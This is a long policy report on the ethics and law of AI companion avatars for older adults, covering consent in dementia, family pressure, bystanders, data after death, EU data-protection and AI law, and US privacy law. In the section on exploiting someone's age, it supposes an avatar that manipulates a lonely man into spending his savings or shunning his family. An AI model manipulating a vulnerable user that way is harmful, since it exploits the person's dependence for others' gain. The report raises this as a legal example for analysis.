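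Surveys can help a little when a family has nothing else to go on. Berridge (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, reports that 69.3% of respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. A son who thinks his mother "wouldn't mind" being fooled should therefore have a specific reason for thinking so, although he can't learn from a survey what she would have chosen.

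An older woman can spare her son from guessing what she would want by writing advance instructions while she has capacity. They might allow a talking companion but no camera, and alerts to her son but no transcripts. Instructions about specific devices go out of date quickly. From a ten-year-old instruction against "cameras", a family can't tell whether she would accept software that infers mood from her voice. If she adds that she does not want her children to know when she is sad, they can apply that to products she had never heard of.

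### Borrowing the rules of research

Portacolone and colleagues argue that the makers of companions for people with cognitive impairment should learn from medical research. Monitoring can violate privacy, so whoever introduces it has a strong duty to get consent, or assent from those who cannot consent. But a person with a progressive disease will eventually forget having agreed. Medical researchers already face this problem, and ethics committees tell them how to handle it. Researchers regularly remind participants that they are in a study. When someone is too impaired to understand that, the researchers involve a surrogate or end that person's participation.

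In 2020 Portacolone and colleagues found no comparable guidelines for artificial companions. This left care providers and relatives to handle consent, though they usually have little experience of obtaining it and may put their own peace of mind first. As a result, they could give a companion to someone who would never have accepted it when well. The researchers want users to be reminded that they agreed and may stop at any time for any reason, and they want proxies to decide only according to the user's values. They think further study is needed on how far research procedures can be adapted.

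Research is an imperfect analogy because a study mainly benefits future patients, and a participant usually loses little when it stops. An avatar is supposed to benefit its user, and a strict rule would remove it when dementia had left her with the least other company. Doctors continue to treat patients who lose capacity, acting in the patients' interests and with someone else's authority.

The research rule does fit what an avatar does for other people. A company that uses a woman's conversations to improve its product, or sends scores to her health plan, is much like a researcher. Those uses should stop when she no longer understands them. Conversation and fall alerts could continue if a proxy agreed and she still seemed to welcome them. These uses are harder to separate with a pet run by a remote operator, because the operator cannot talk to her without hearing her.

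An avatar could remind a woman who does not remember yesterday by saying each morning, "I'm a computer program. I keep notes, and your daughter reads some of them. Shall I stay on?" This would be news to her every time, and it might frighten her. Staff at the care organisation Portacolone interviewed played down the monitoring for that reason. But if she is alarmed whenever she learns what the device does, her contentment the rest of the time depends on not knowing, so it is poor evidence of assent.

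Present wishes can also conflict with past ones. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's earlier, considered wishes should take priority because they express the values she built her life around. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that the person with dementia must live with the result, and that others should not sacrifice her present interests to a plan she no longer recognises. Portacolone and colleagues raise the same problem but do not resolve it.

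The decision is easier when the person agreed to the avatar in the past but objects now. If a man accepted one at 75 and at 82 throws a towel over it whenever he comes into the room, his family should take it away, because in giving permission he did not ask to be watched against his will.

It is harder to decide what to do when someone refused recording in advance but now enjoys the avatar. Suppose a retired judge wrote that no machine was ever to record her at home, and she now laughs with a cartoon dog for an hour every afternoon. An avatar that talked without storing or sending anything would respect most of what she wrote and let her keep the dog. If her family can't get one, they should consider why she objected. If she feared that strangers would hear her, that fear is as well founded now as it was then, but if she only thought talking machines were silly, she seems to have changed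 her mind.

### Planning while there is time

The best-studied aid to such planning is Let's Talk Tech, a web application that a person with mild dementia and a care partner work through together without a professional. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) describe its design and a pilot in *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*.

The application has four modules, on location tracking, activity sensors in the home, web cameras and artificial companion robots. Each explains what the technology does and its main benefits and risks, then prompts the pair to discuss how they feel about it. The person with dementia then records whether she would want it and on what conditions. Each module also offers alternatives, so she can refuse the technology without refusing help. At the end the pair receive a summary, which they can change later.

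The researchers invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Of these, 33 enrolled with a care partner and 29 completed the study. The pairs answered 485 of the 493 main questions. About half reported some discomfort, such as fear of the future or of being a burden, but all said the conversation was worth it. Most called the tool balanced, though five people thought it favoured technology and none thought it was slanted against technology.

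*Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2023) compares the pairs' answers before and after. Care partners knew more about the other person's preferences and felt better prepared to make decisions. In the lecture, Berridge says their accuracy about those preferences improved by 30.5%, which suggests that many had been guessing wrongly about somebody they lived with. People with dementia gained less, improving their understanding of two of the four technologies.

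The pilot had no comparison group, and the second survey came on average four days after the pair finished the application. Care partners who had just helped record someone's preferences would almost certainly know them better. The pilot was too short to show whether they would respect a refusal two years later, after a bad fall. All but one of the pairs were couples, so it also provides little evidence about parents and adult children, between whom Berridge and Wetle found sharp disagreement.

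Some participants were unclear about what a companion robot could do, so their answers to the module on these robots may be a poor guide to whether they would want an avatar. Participants from 12 pairs asked for more scenarios about the future. These might help, but people are bad at predicting what they will want, and Alzheimer's makes imagining hypothetical situations harder. The tool also has to be used early in the disease. Two people whose care partners thought they had already reached the middle stage struggled to understand the questions.

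A record of preferences is useful only if the people making decisions see it. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, asked 15 more pairs and 32 clinicians about sharing these records. Ten of the care partners wanted to share the report with family and eight with clinicians. Thirty of the clinicians wanted to receive such reports, 25 of them through the electronic health record. One care partner in the pilot had a reason for sharing because she expected that her husband's three children from outside their marriage might dispute what he wanted.

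Stronger evidence may come from a randomised trial at the University of Washington. FindATrial's *A tool to help families make decisions about technology use* lists a planned enrolment of 240. According to Veeva's *The Let's Talk Tech Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*, the comparison group does nothing, and the last survey comes three months after the first. The trial should show whether pairs who use the tool do better than pairs who don't, but not whether an hour's talk with a leaflet would have worked as well.

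### The avatar or the nursing home

Telling someone that she must accept the avatar or move to a nursing home can be honest. If she has fallen four times and nobody can stay with her at night, her daughter would be wrong to hide the likely alternative. Describing the alternative becomes pressure when the speaker controls it and uses it to get her to agree. A son who could keep visiting twice a week, but says he will stop unless his mother accepts a camera, is pressuring her.

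Families often do more than ask. Berridge describes relatives who pressure, moralise, issue ultimatums, override a refusal or conceal the device. She attributes much of this to families having to make these choices alone, without anyone telling them about the risks. That reasonably explains clumsiness, but it does not excuse concealment, because older people cannot consent to a device they don't know about.

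It would help if someone who gains nothing from the answer asked the older person in private whether she wants the device. A trial period with a fixed end date would also help, because the device would be removed unless she asked to keep it, and she would not have to start an argument to get rid of it.

Public programmes can create the same pressure through the terms on which they offer an avatar. If an agency offers one on top of a client's usual visits, she can refuse it and keep the visits. If the avatar replaces visits, as the care.coach tablet replaced 11 a week for the man in Massachusetts, she needs to know that before she agrees. If the agency provides other help only to clients who accept monitoring, her agreement is barely voluntary. Berridge quotes a state Medicaid manager who asked, "How informed is the person?" and worried about clients whose representatives care only about safety.

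Officials who visit homes often cannot tell whether a person agreed to be monitored. In September 2021 Berridge informally surveyed 42 investigators from Washington State's Adult Protective Services, which looks into the abuse and neglect of vulnerable adults. Forty had seen web cameras in homes or care facilities or believed they were in use. Twenty-five had been unsure whether a person had consented to a monitoring device or been consulted about it, and 31 had not known what to recommend when someone lacked the capacity to consent. Only one had met a person who objected to a device, which may mean that most people were content or that some did not know about the device.

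### People who never agreed

The most common worry among these investigators, reported by thirty-six of them, was that their own visits might not be private, because they saw a recording device or suspected a hidden one. If an investigator asks an older woman whether her son takes her money, and the son can listen through a device in the room, she has good reason to say that everything is fine.

Bystanders usually have no chance to consent to being recorded. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* gives an invented case in which an old man has gone to bed and his children sit in the living room discussing how to clear out the house after he dies. One of them strokes their father's robot pet and accidentally switches it on. The robot can record sound and video and stores data on a cloud server. The children would hate for their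 father to hear the conversation, even though it is ordinary and not especially shameful.

A spouse has the most at stake. A husband who lives with an avatar's user may be recorded as often as she is, and he cannot avoid it without leaving home. He may also decide for her when she loses capacity, so his dislike of being overheard could influence a decision that ought to depend on her wishes. Let's Talk Tech prompts both partners to talk about their feelings but documents only the preferences of the person with dementia. It would be useful for a couple to write down the husband's preferences as well.

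A visitor who objects to being recorded can leave, but the user then has less company, and the device is meant to relieve loneliness. A care worker who objects may lose the job, so her agreement is weak evidence of consent. Her employer can at least tell her about the device before her first shift, which nobody did for Jim Anderson's carer, Youa Vang.

Responsibility for telling people they may be recorded is clearer in a care home than in a private one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that care homes have formal procedures and managers, while policies and record-keeping in private homes vary widely. They recommend visible controls for consent and muting. These help visitors who know what the device is and feel entitled to touch it. A plumber probably won't mute a customer's avatar, so the household has to tell him about it or switch it off. Mentioning the microphone is a courtesy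 even where the law doesn't require it, and state laws on recording conversations may require more.

Bystanders can also learn things about the user. Zhong and Schmiedel report research on robots that accompany care home residents to therapy. People wanted conversation to be personal enough to be pleasant, but one relative thought a robot in the hallway should stick to trivial topics. The same caution applies when a home avatar announces a monthly depression questionnaire in front of visitors.

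### After the user's death

An avatar's user may die and leave behind years of recordings, transcripts and mood scores, and few people will have thought about what should happen to this data. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) describes a Canadian study of what should become of companion robots, and the secrets they hold, when their owners die. "We don't know the answers," said Clara Xie, a University of Calgary doctoral student working at the University of Manitoba, in October. Her study is participatory, so older people are helping to work them out.

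The law often gives little guidance on who controls a person's data after death. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) notes that the European Union's data-protection regulation excludes the data of people who have died. The paper also distinguishes between reading what somebody left and making something new from it. A woman might be happy for her family to read her diary but not for an AI to use it to generate new statements in her name. Years of recorded conversation would be ideal material for an imitation of her voice and manner, and a grieving husband might badly want one.

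*Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a study of general-purpose AI chatbots, proposes that companies offer verifiable deletion after death, let chosen heirs control the data, and limit later uses to those the person agreed to. Its review of privacy policies found that companies mostly manage a dead user's data through the user's account. In one case, anyone with access to the account could have the history deleted without proving that the user had died. Many caregivers hold an older person's passwords, so one child could read or erase everything before the other children ask about it.

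Heirs also have to decide what happens to the companion itself. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* raises the inheritance of a user's memories and the possibility that the maker discontinues the product, in which case a family may want to move the recordings elsewhere. The user could settle much of this in her advance instructions by stating who may have the recordings, what they may do with them and when the company must delete the rest.

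An older woman cannot decide on everyone's behalf what happens to her recordings after she dies, because they are also about other people. If she told her avatar about her son's drinking, for example, his sister may inherit the transcripts and read them while he is still alive.

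## European data-protection and AI law

While the woman is alive, European law gives both her and her son some control over that transcript. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable living person. The European Union (EU) adopted the AI Act in 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and its rules take effect in stages. A company that offers avatars to people in the EU has to comply with both laws, even if it is American.

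Suppose the 84-year-old who told her avatar "I slept badly again" lives in Utrecht and rents the avatar from a company that also sends alerts to her daughter.

### Who is responsible for the data

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to use the data. The company is the controller here because it chose what the avatar records and keeps conversations to improve its software. The cloud firm that stores the recordings on the company's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. A speech-recognition supplier is also a processor if it only returns transcripts, but if it keeps the older person's audio to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use.

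A care agency that supplies the avatar and decides that the avatar will ask about depression every month is also a controller. If the agency and the company decide these things together, they are joint controllers, and the older person can make her requests to either one, so that neither can keep referring her to the other.

### A legal basis for listening

A controller needs a legal basis for each use of the data. The company can rely on its contract with the woman for whatever the service needs, such as hearing her question in order to answer it. The service doesn't need her data to improve next year's product, so for that the company needs either her consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs hers. If it relies on legitimate interest, she can object. Consent suits optional features such as the alerts to her daughter, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

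A contract is a legal basis for recording an older woman only if she is a party to it. If her daughter ordered the avatar and accepted the terms, the company has a contract with the daughter and must find another basis for recording the mother. It must also tell the mother directly what data it collects, why, how long it keeps the data and who receives them.

### When a bad night becomes health data

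Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of especially sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies. This category includes health data, a term that the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted broadly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier law, the court held that a Swedish church volunteer had published health data when she wrote on a website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. In 2024 it held that customers' orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when the medicines need no prescription.

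The woman's medication record is therefore health data. One remark about a bad night might not be, but a log that reads "Sleep: poor. Third report this week" almost certainly is, because the company keeps it to detect a decline in her health. A mood label is harder to classify because sadness alone is not an illness, but the label is health data if the company collects it to watch for depression. A wrong label is still personal data, and she can have it corrected.

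Voice and video count as biometric data under Article 9 of the GDPR only when someone processes them to identify a person. A voiceprint that lets the avatar distinguish an older woman from her husband meets this test, but an ordinary recording of her voice does not. Measuring her pitch and pauses to estimate her mood does not identify anyone, so only the mood estimate is likely to be sensitive, as health data.

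The company's most useful exception is explicit consent, which requires a clear statement about the sensitive data, not just acceptance of general terms. A care agency may instead rely on the exception for health and social care if the staff responsible are bound by professional secrecy, but a company selling companionship probably cannot. Another exception allows data to be used to protect the life of someone who is unable to consent. It would cover sending an ambulance to a woman who has collapsed, but not years of recording a man with dementia. National law determines who can consent for him.

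The GDPR's legal bases are hard to apply to bystanders. If a visiting neighbour mentions that she has started chemotherapy, the company has neither a contract with her nor her consent. It might claim a legitimate interest in processing her ordinary conversation, but that does not satisfy Article 9, which covers health data. The software has to process her speech before it can identify health information in it, so the safest course is not to store visitors' speech at all.

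### What the company may keep

The company may collect only the data its purposes require. If it uses a camera all day only to detect that the woman has entered the room, it should have to explain why a motion sensor would not be enough. Processing sound inside the device can also help the company meet this requirement, although the GDPR does not prescribe any particular technique.

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them, but the regulation sets no general time limit. ElliQ's maker keeps personal information for at least six years after a customer leaves. A company doing this in Europe would have to justify the period separately for each kind of data. Tax law may be a reason to keep invoices, but not a customer's conversations with the avatar about her marriage.

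An older woman recorded by a home avatar can ask the company for a free copy of her data, and the company normally has a month to reply. The right covers what the company inferred about her as well as what she said, so it is her best way to find mood labels she never saw. She can also ask who received them. Her daughter has no such right to her mother's data but can act on her behalf if authorised. If a transcript mentions her son's drinking, he can ask for the data about himself, but the company must weigh his request against his mother's privacy.

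A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. European regulators have listed nine signs of high risk and generally expect an assessment when two are present. A home avatar usually has at least four, because it is a new technology that systematically monitors vulnerable people and collects sensitive data about them. The assessment covers what the processing involves, whether it is necessary and proportionate, what risks it poses, and how the controller will address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before processing begins. The controller does not have to publish the assessment, so a family comparing two avatars may never see the assessment for either.

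Breaking the GDPR's main rules can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", so a grandmother who has her avatar record the children singing needs no legal basis. But the company that provides the avatar is still subject to the GDPR, even if everyone who uses it is exempt.

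The Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. Mrs Lindqvist could not rely on it because she had published her remarks on the open internet, and neither could a son who posts clips of his confused father on a public social media page. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had put a camera on his house after repeated attacks on his family. The court held that the exemption did not apply because the camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. An avatar whose camera can see into a shared hallway could fall outside the exemption for the same reason.

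It is less clear whether the household exemption covers a daughter who monitors a home she does not live in. In *Ryneš* the court objected that the camera pointed outwards from the private setting of the person using it. Taken literally, this counts against the daughter, because her mother's bedroom is her mother's private setting. But the exemption depends on the kind of activity rather than where it takes place, and looking after a parent is an ordinary part of family life. Neither judgment settles the question. If the exemption does not apply, the daughter is a controller and must inform her mother and the visitors, though few daughters would know that they have these duties.

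Even where the exemption applies, a family's recordings are still subject to national laws on privacy and secret recording. In Germany, for instance, recording someone's private conversation without authority can be a crime.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes to the AI Act and the GDPR. The EU has adopted the AI Act changes. The GDPR changes were still before the Council, where national governments negotiate, on 11 June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The governments' latest compromise text, from May, had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms. Parliament and the Council must both approve a text before any GDPR changes become law.

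One of the dropped reforms would have made it easier for companies to share data about avatar users by treating information as personal only for those who could realistically identify the person. If a university or advertiser could not work out who had said "I slept badly again", the GDPR would not have covered its use of those words. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules* reports that a leaked draft would also have limited health data to information that directly reveals someone's health. Illness inferred from pauses in speech might then have lost the protection of Article 9, but the Commission left this change out of its formal proposal.

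### What counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's because it includes data that cannot identify anyone. Measurements of an older person's vocal pitch can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act even when Article 9 of the GDPR does not treat them as such.

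The most detailed explanation is in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a draft from May that does not bind the courts. Software that merely notes a smile or a raised voice is not recognising emotion, but it is if it goes on to infer happiness or anger. Calling the result an "angry attitude" makes no difference. Pain and fatigue are physical states and do not count as emotions. The same software can therefore have a different status under each law:

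| What the software does | Sensitive under Article 9 of the GDPR? | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises her by her voice | Yes, biometric data | No |
| Labels her sad from her tone | Probably, if used to watch her health | Yes |
| Labels her sad from a written transcript | Probably, if used to watch her health | Probably not |
| Infers from her voice that she is tired | Possibly, as health data | No |
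| Scores her answers to a depression questionnaire | Yes, health data | Probably not, if it uses only her words |

Under the European Commission's draft, language-based companions are not high-risk in themselves, but they can be if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video. This gives companies a reason to analyse only words. Doing so would be somewhat less intrusive for an older woman using the companion, but her daughter could receive the same message about her low mood with fewer legal safeguards.

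The line between inferring mood from words and inferring it from tone of voice is also becoming harder to draw. If the software analyses only a transcript, the company can show that the mood label came from the words. With a newer model that processes sound directly, the company may be unable to say whether the words or the tone led to the label. If the company's stated purpose includes detecting mood, it would be unwise to assume that such a model is exempt.

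### Exploiting someone's age

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The ban applies when a system aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not depend on biometric data, so it can also apply to an avatar that analyses only words.

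An avatar that persuaded a lonely man to spend his savings, or to stop seeing his family because they "don't understand him", could well fall under the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Offering him a slightly more expensive subscription when he sounds sad would be harder to challenge. A regulator would have to show that the avatar had exploited a vulnerability covered by the Act and that the extra few euros a month caused significant harm. Consumer law on unfair sales practices may be more useful in that case.

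### High-risk duties and their dates

The AI Act treats all emotion recognition systems that it does not ban as high-risk, even if only the user sees the result. The Commission's draft gives the example of a smart watch that monitors its owner's mood and suggests ways to improve it. By the same reasoning, an avatar that detects sadness in a woman's voice is high-risk whether it only asks how she is feeling or reports her sadness to a nurse.

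The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, will have to manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The training data must represent the people the system is meant for, which would be hard to show for software trained mostly on young, healthy faces. An organisation that uses the system will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to supervise it.

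An avatar without emotion recognition can be high-risk for other reasons. An AI system is high-risk if a public body uses it to decide whether someone qualifies for care or whether to reduce that care, or if an insurer uses it to price a person's health insurance. Software that screens for depression may also count as a medical device, and if an outside body has to assess it as one, the AI Act's high-risk rules for products can apply.

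Companies do not have to meet these duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on exploiting vulnerability and on inferring emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties to tell people about AI and emotion recognition (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
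| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Under the regulation's transitional rule, a company that lawfully sells at least one unit of an emotion-reading avatar before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. An avatar that gets major new features every few months would probably lose this exemption quickly, but an unchanged one could keep it for years. Families may therefore still be able to buy avatars in 2029 that nobody has tested to the new standard.

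The same regulation leaves the GDPR's text unchanged but allows companies to use sensitive data to find and correct bias in AI systems where this is strictly necessary. With the required safeguards, a company could use health data to check whether its software wrongly classifies the still face of someone with Parkinson's disease as sad.

### The duty to tell people

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, list AI companions, robotic pets and avatars among the systems covered. The guidelines are final, but only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

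Avatar makers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Commission rules out this exception where older people or people with cognitive disabilities may use the system and would find it less obvious. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant". One clear notice is enough for most AI systems, but companions and systems used by older people are likely to need regular reminders. The avatar must also say that it is an AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

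These rules would not have required anyone to tell Jim Anderson about the people behind Pony, because they cover AI-generated replies and a worker typed Pony's. The duty might also not apply if workers reviewed and sent replies drafted by AI. A user in Europe would have to rely on consumer law and the GDPR's rules on informing people to learn that a person was watching.

The deployer of an emotion recognition system, meaning the person or organisation using it under their own authority, has a separate duty to inform everyone exposed to it, including visitors, by the time they are first exposed. This duty applies even if the software analyses a recording later. Giving notice does not make the emotion recognition lawful. The notice can be spoken, written or an icon, and it need not explain why the system is there, though the GDPR requires the controller to explain that.

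Violations of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is lower for small companies.

### A daughter who installs the avatar herself

If a care agency installs an avatar that infers emotions from voice in an older woman's kitchen, the agency is a deployer under the AI Act and must tell her under Article 50. A daughter who installs the same avatar for her mother probably doesn't have to, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

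The company might be the deployer instead. The European Commission accepts that one company can be both provider and deployer, and defines authority over a system as responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. The daughter decided to put the avatar in the kitchen. But the company runs the analysis on its own servers, decides what the labels mean and may use them to improve its products. This is a good reason to treat it as the deployer, at least for its own uses of the labels. The objection is that almost every firm that runs its software online would then be a deployer, and the Act's distinction between selling a system and using it would mean little.

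If neither the daughter nor the company is the deployer, the AI Act does not require anyone to tell the mother that software is reading her emotions. The company must still make sure the avatar discloses that it is AI, even if the daughter would prefer otherwise. From December 2027, the company must also meet the provider's duties for high-risk systems, unless the transitional rule applies. Most importantly, as a controller under the GDPR, it must tell the mother what data it collects about her. These rules do not stop the daughter from installing the avatar, but they should make it difficult for her to keep its purpose secret.

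The daughter could become a deployer if she is paid to provide care, as relatives are in some European countries, and uses the avatar as part of that work. The Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it. The guidelines can therefore be read as making her mother's right to know depend on a care allowance, which would be odd.

### An avatar that reads a care worker's emotions

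The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret "workplace" broadly and include temporary and mobile sites, so an older person's home very likely counts while a paid aide is there helping them wash and dress.

An agency that used the avatar to check whether its aides were cheerful would almost certainly break the law, as would a company that sold the avatar for that purpose. Both would face the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. A family that employs the aide directly could argue that the ban does not bind it because it is acting privately, but that argument is uncertain and would not protect the company.

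The more likely problem is that an avatar meant to analyse only the mother's emotions also picks up the aide's voice. The 2025 guidelines allow shops to use emotion recognition on customers in some circumstances, provided they do not track employees. An avatar could stay within the same limit by ignoring every voice but the mother's, but it would have to recognise her voice to do so. That creates biometric data under Article 9 of the GDPR and requires her explicit consent or another exception. Turning off mood analysis during the aide's visits is simpler and avoids the problem.

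The family may want the avatar to listen to the aide because they fear abuse, which the client may be unable to complain about. Protecting a frail woman from a violent aide is a safety reason in the ordinary sense, but the Commission reads the safety exception narrowly. Software that often mistakes one emotion for another could also ruin an innocent worker's reputation.

The family can get much of the same protection without emotion recognition. In Jim Anderson's case, the warning sign was an aide shouting at him. Under the Commission's draft, software that detects a raised voice does not count as emotion recognition unless it infers that the speaker is angry. The avatar could report "loud voices at 10:14" and leave a person to find out why. If an agency or company is responsible for the recording, the GDPR still requires it to tell the aide. Somebody should also speak to her before drawing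 conclusions, since aides have to raise their voices for clients with poor hearing.

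## Law in the United States and China

If the same 84-year-old lived in Spokane, Washington, instead of Utrecht, no single law would cover everything her avatar records, because the United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Instead, a health-privacy law binds certain organisations, a consumer-protection agency pursues some companies, and state laws differ widely. Her rights over the words "I slept badly again" would therefore depend on where she lives and who supplied the device.

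### The same avatar from a son and from a health plan

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health plans, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their claims. It also applies to their "business associates", companies that handle identifiable health information on their behalf. An avatar maker can be a business associate for one customer and have no HIPAA duties for another.

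The US Department of Health and Human Services works through examples of phone apps in HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016), which HHS still lists as guidance for developers. Its answers depend on whom the developer works for, not on the type of device, so they carry over to avatars:

| How she gets the avatar | Does HIPAA bind the company that makes it? |
|---|---|
| Her son buys it | No |
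| Her doctor recommends it, and she sends the doctor its reports | No |
| The company links it to her doctor's records at her request | No |
| Her clinic hires the company to monitor her | Yes |
| Her health plan offers it to members | Yes |

In one of HHS's examples, a developer supplies an app to a health plan and sells a separate version to the public. HIPAA applies to the developer only for the plan's version, as long as the developer keeps the two sets of data separate. Two older people with identical avatars could therefore have different privacy rights if one received the avatar from a health plan and the other's family bought it.

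The sister whose health plan provides her avatar can get a copy of her health records, and nobody bound by HIPAA can sell them without her written authorisation. The company's privacy policy sets most of the terms for the other sister, unless state law adds to them.

HIPAA does much less to protect the first sister from the plan itself. A plan can use members' health information for payment and to run its business without asking them. In HHS's example, a plan analyses that information and members' use of the app to see how well its wellness programmes work. A woman who mainly fears advertisers is safer with the plan's avatar, but if she is more worried that the plan will learn she is becoming forgetful, she may prefer the one her son buys.

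Intuition Robotics says that HIPAA does not apply to ElliQ. This fits private sales, but it may not be true for every Medicaid client, because Medicaid, which pays for ElliQ for some people in Washington, counts as a health plan under HIPAA. HHS advises developers to ask who pays them and who directs them to collect the data. A company that screens clients for depression on a programme's behalf looks much more like a business associate than one that only sells the programme a subscription.

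### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to an avatar company whether or not HIPAA does. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The ban protects users best when a company has made a specific promise. For example, a company that records video after promising never to do so has deceived its customers. If a company's policy openly allows it to keep conversations for six years, the FTC would have to show that keeping them is unfair, which is harder.

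In May 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. According to the complaint, one employee spent months viewing thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague discovered it. Ring also allegedly trained algorithms on customers' videos without their consent, relying on a phrase about "product improvement and development" in its terms. Poor security let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some hackers spoke through the cameras to threaten and insult people, including elderly people.

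The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million for refunds and tighten its controls on who could watch videos. Ring also had to delete videos and facial data it had obtained before 2018, along with anything it had developed from them.

On the same day, the FTC and the Justice Department announced a settlement with Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. They alleged that Amazon had assured users they could delete voice recordings and location data, but had kept some of the data for years and used it to improve Alexa. When parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it allegedly kept transcripts in some databases. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using voice data to develop products once a customer had asked to have it deleted.

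Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The cases concern a camera and a voice assistant, but a home avatar could have the weaknesses of both. A hacker might do more damage through an avatar than by shouting through a camera, because the user already trusts its voice.

The FTC took up listening devices again in 2026. Cox Media Group and two partner firms had sold advertisers a service called Active Listening, which recorded nobody, although it supposedly picked up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers. The FTC alleged that the companies were instead reselling email lists at a large markup. The commissioners voted 2–0 to approve the final orders, according to PPC Land.

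The FTC also rejected the firms' claim that people had opted in by accepting an app's terms of service, arguing that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to the use of voice data from inside a home. Quartz (2026) reports that the agency thought the service would have been illegal without true consent even if it had worked. A family that objects to an avatar's terms could cite this position, but a court might not follow it because it comes from a settlement over a product that never listened to anyone.

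Older people may not be a priority for the FTC. According to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, the agency's leaders have moved away from novel uses of the ban on unfair and deceptive practices and towards established laws such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. That law, which was central to the Alexa case, covers children under 13, and there is no equivalent for people over 80. The FTC's September 2025 inquiry into chatbots also concerned their effects on children, as Singer and Sheehan note in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026).

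### Health data and voiceprints under state law

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, fills much of the gap that HIPAA leaves when a son buys the avatar for his mother. It covers information about physical or mental health, including what software infers from other data, so a depression score based on small talk would count. A company needs the mother's consent to collect such data, unless it needs them for a service that she requested herself. Because her son ordered the avatar, the company should ask her. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell them. She can demand that the company and anyone who received the data delete them, and she can sue over violations.

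The Act protects bystanders as well as customers. A neighbour who mentions her chemotherapy in front of the avatar has the same rights over that information as a customer would. A care aide doesn't have these rights, because the Act excludes people acting as employees.

The Act does not cover health information that HIPAA already protects, or data that a contractor handles for a government agency. If the agency is a medical programme such as Medicaid, HIPAA may apply instead. A client could have neither protection if the avatar came from a public social support agency that is not subject to HIPAA.

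Since 2008, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required a company to explain in writing why it wants a person's voiceprint or a scan of her face geometry, and to obtain a written release, before it collects either. The company behind an avatar that learns to tell a woman's voice from her husband's would probably need a release from both. As with the GDPR's rule on biometric data, the Act probably does not cover ordinary recordings or measurements of pitch.

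People in Illinois can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. This gives companies a stronger reason to comply than the distant prospect of an FTC investigation. But the Illinois law exempts government contractors and information collected for health care under HIPAA, so it too protects people who buy an avatar themselves more than those who get one through a public programme.

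### Recording a conversation

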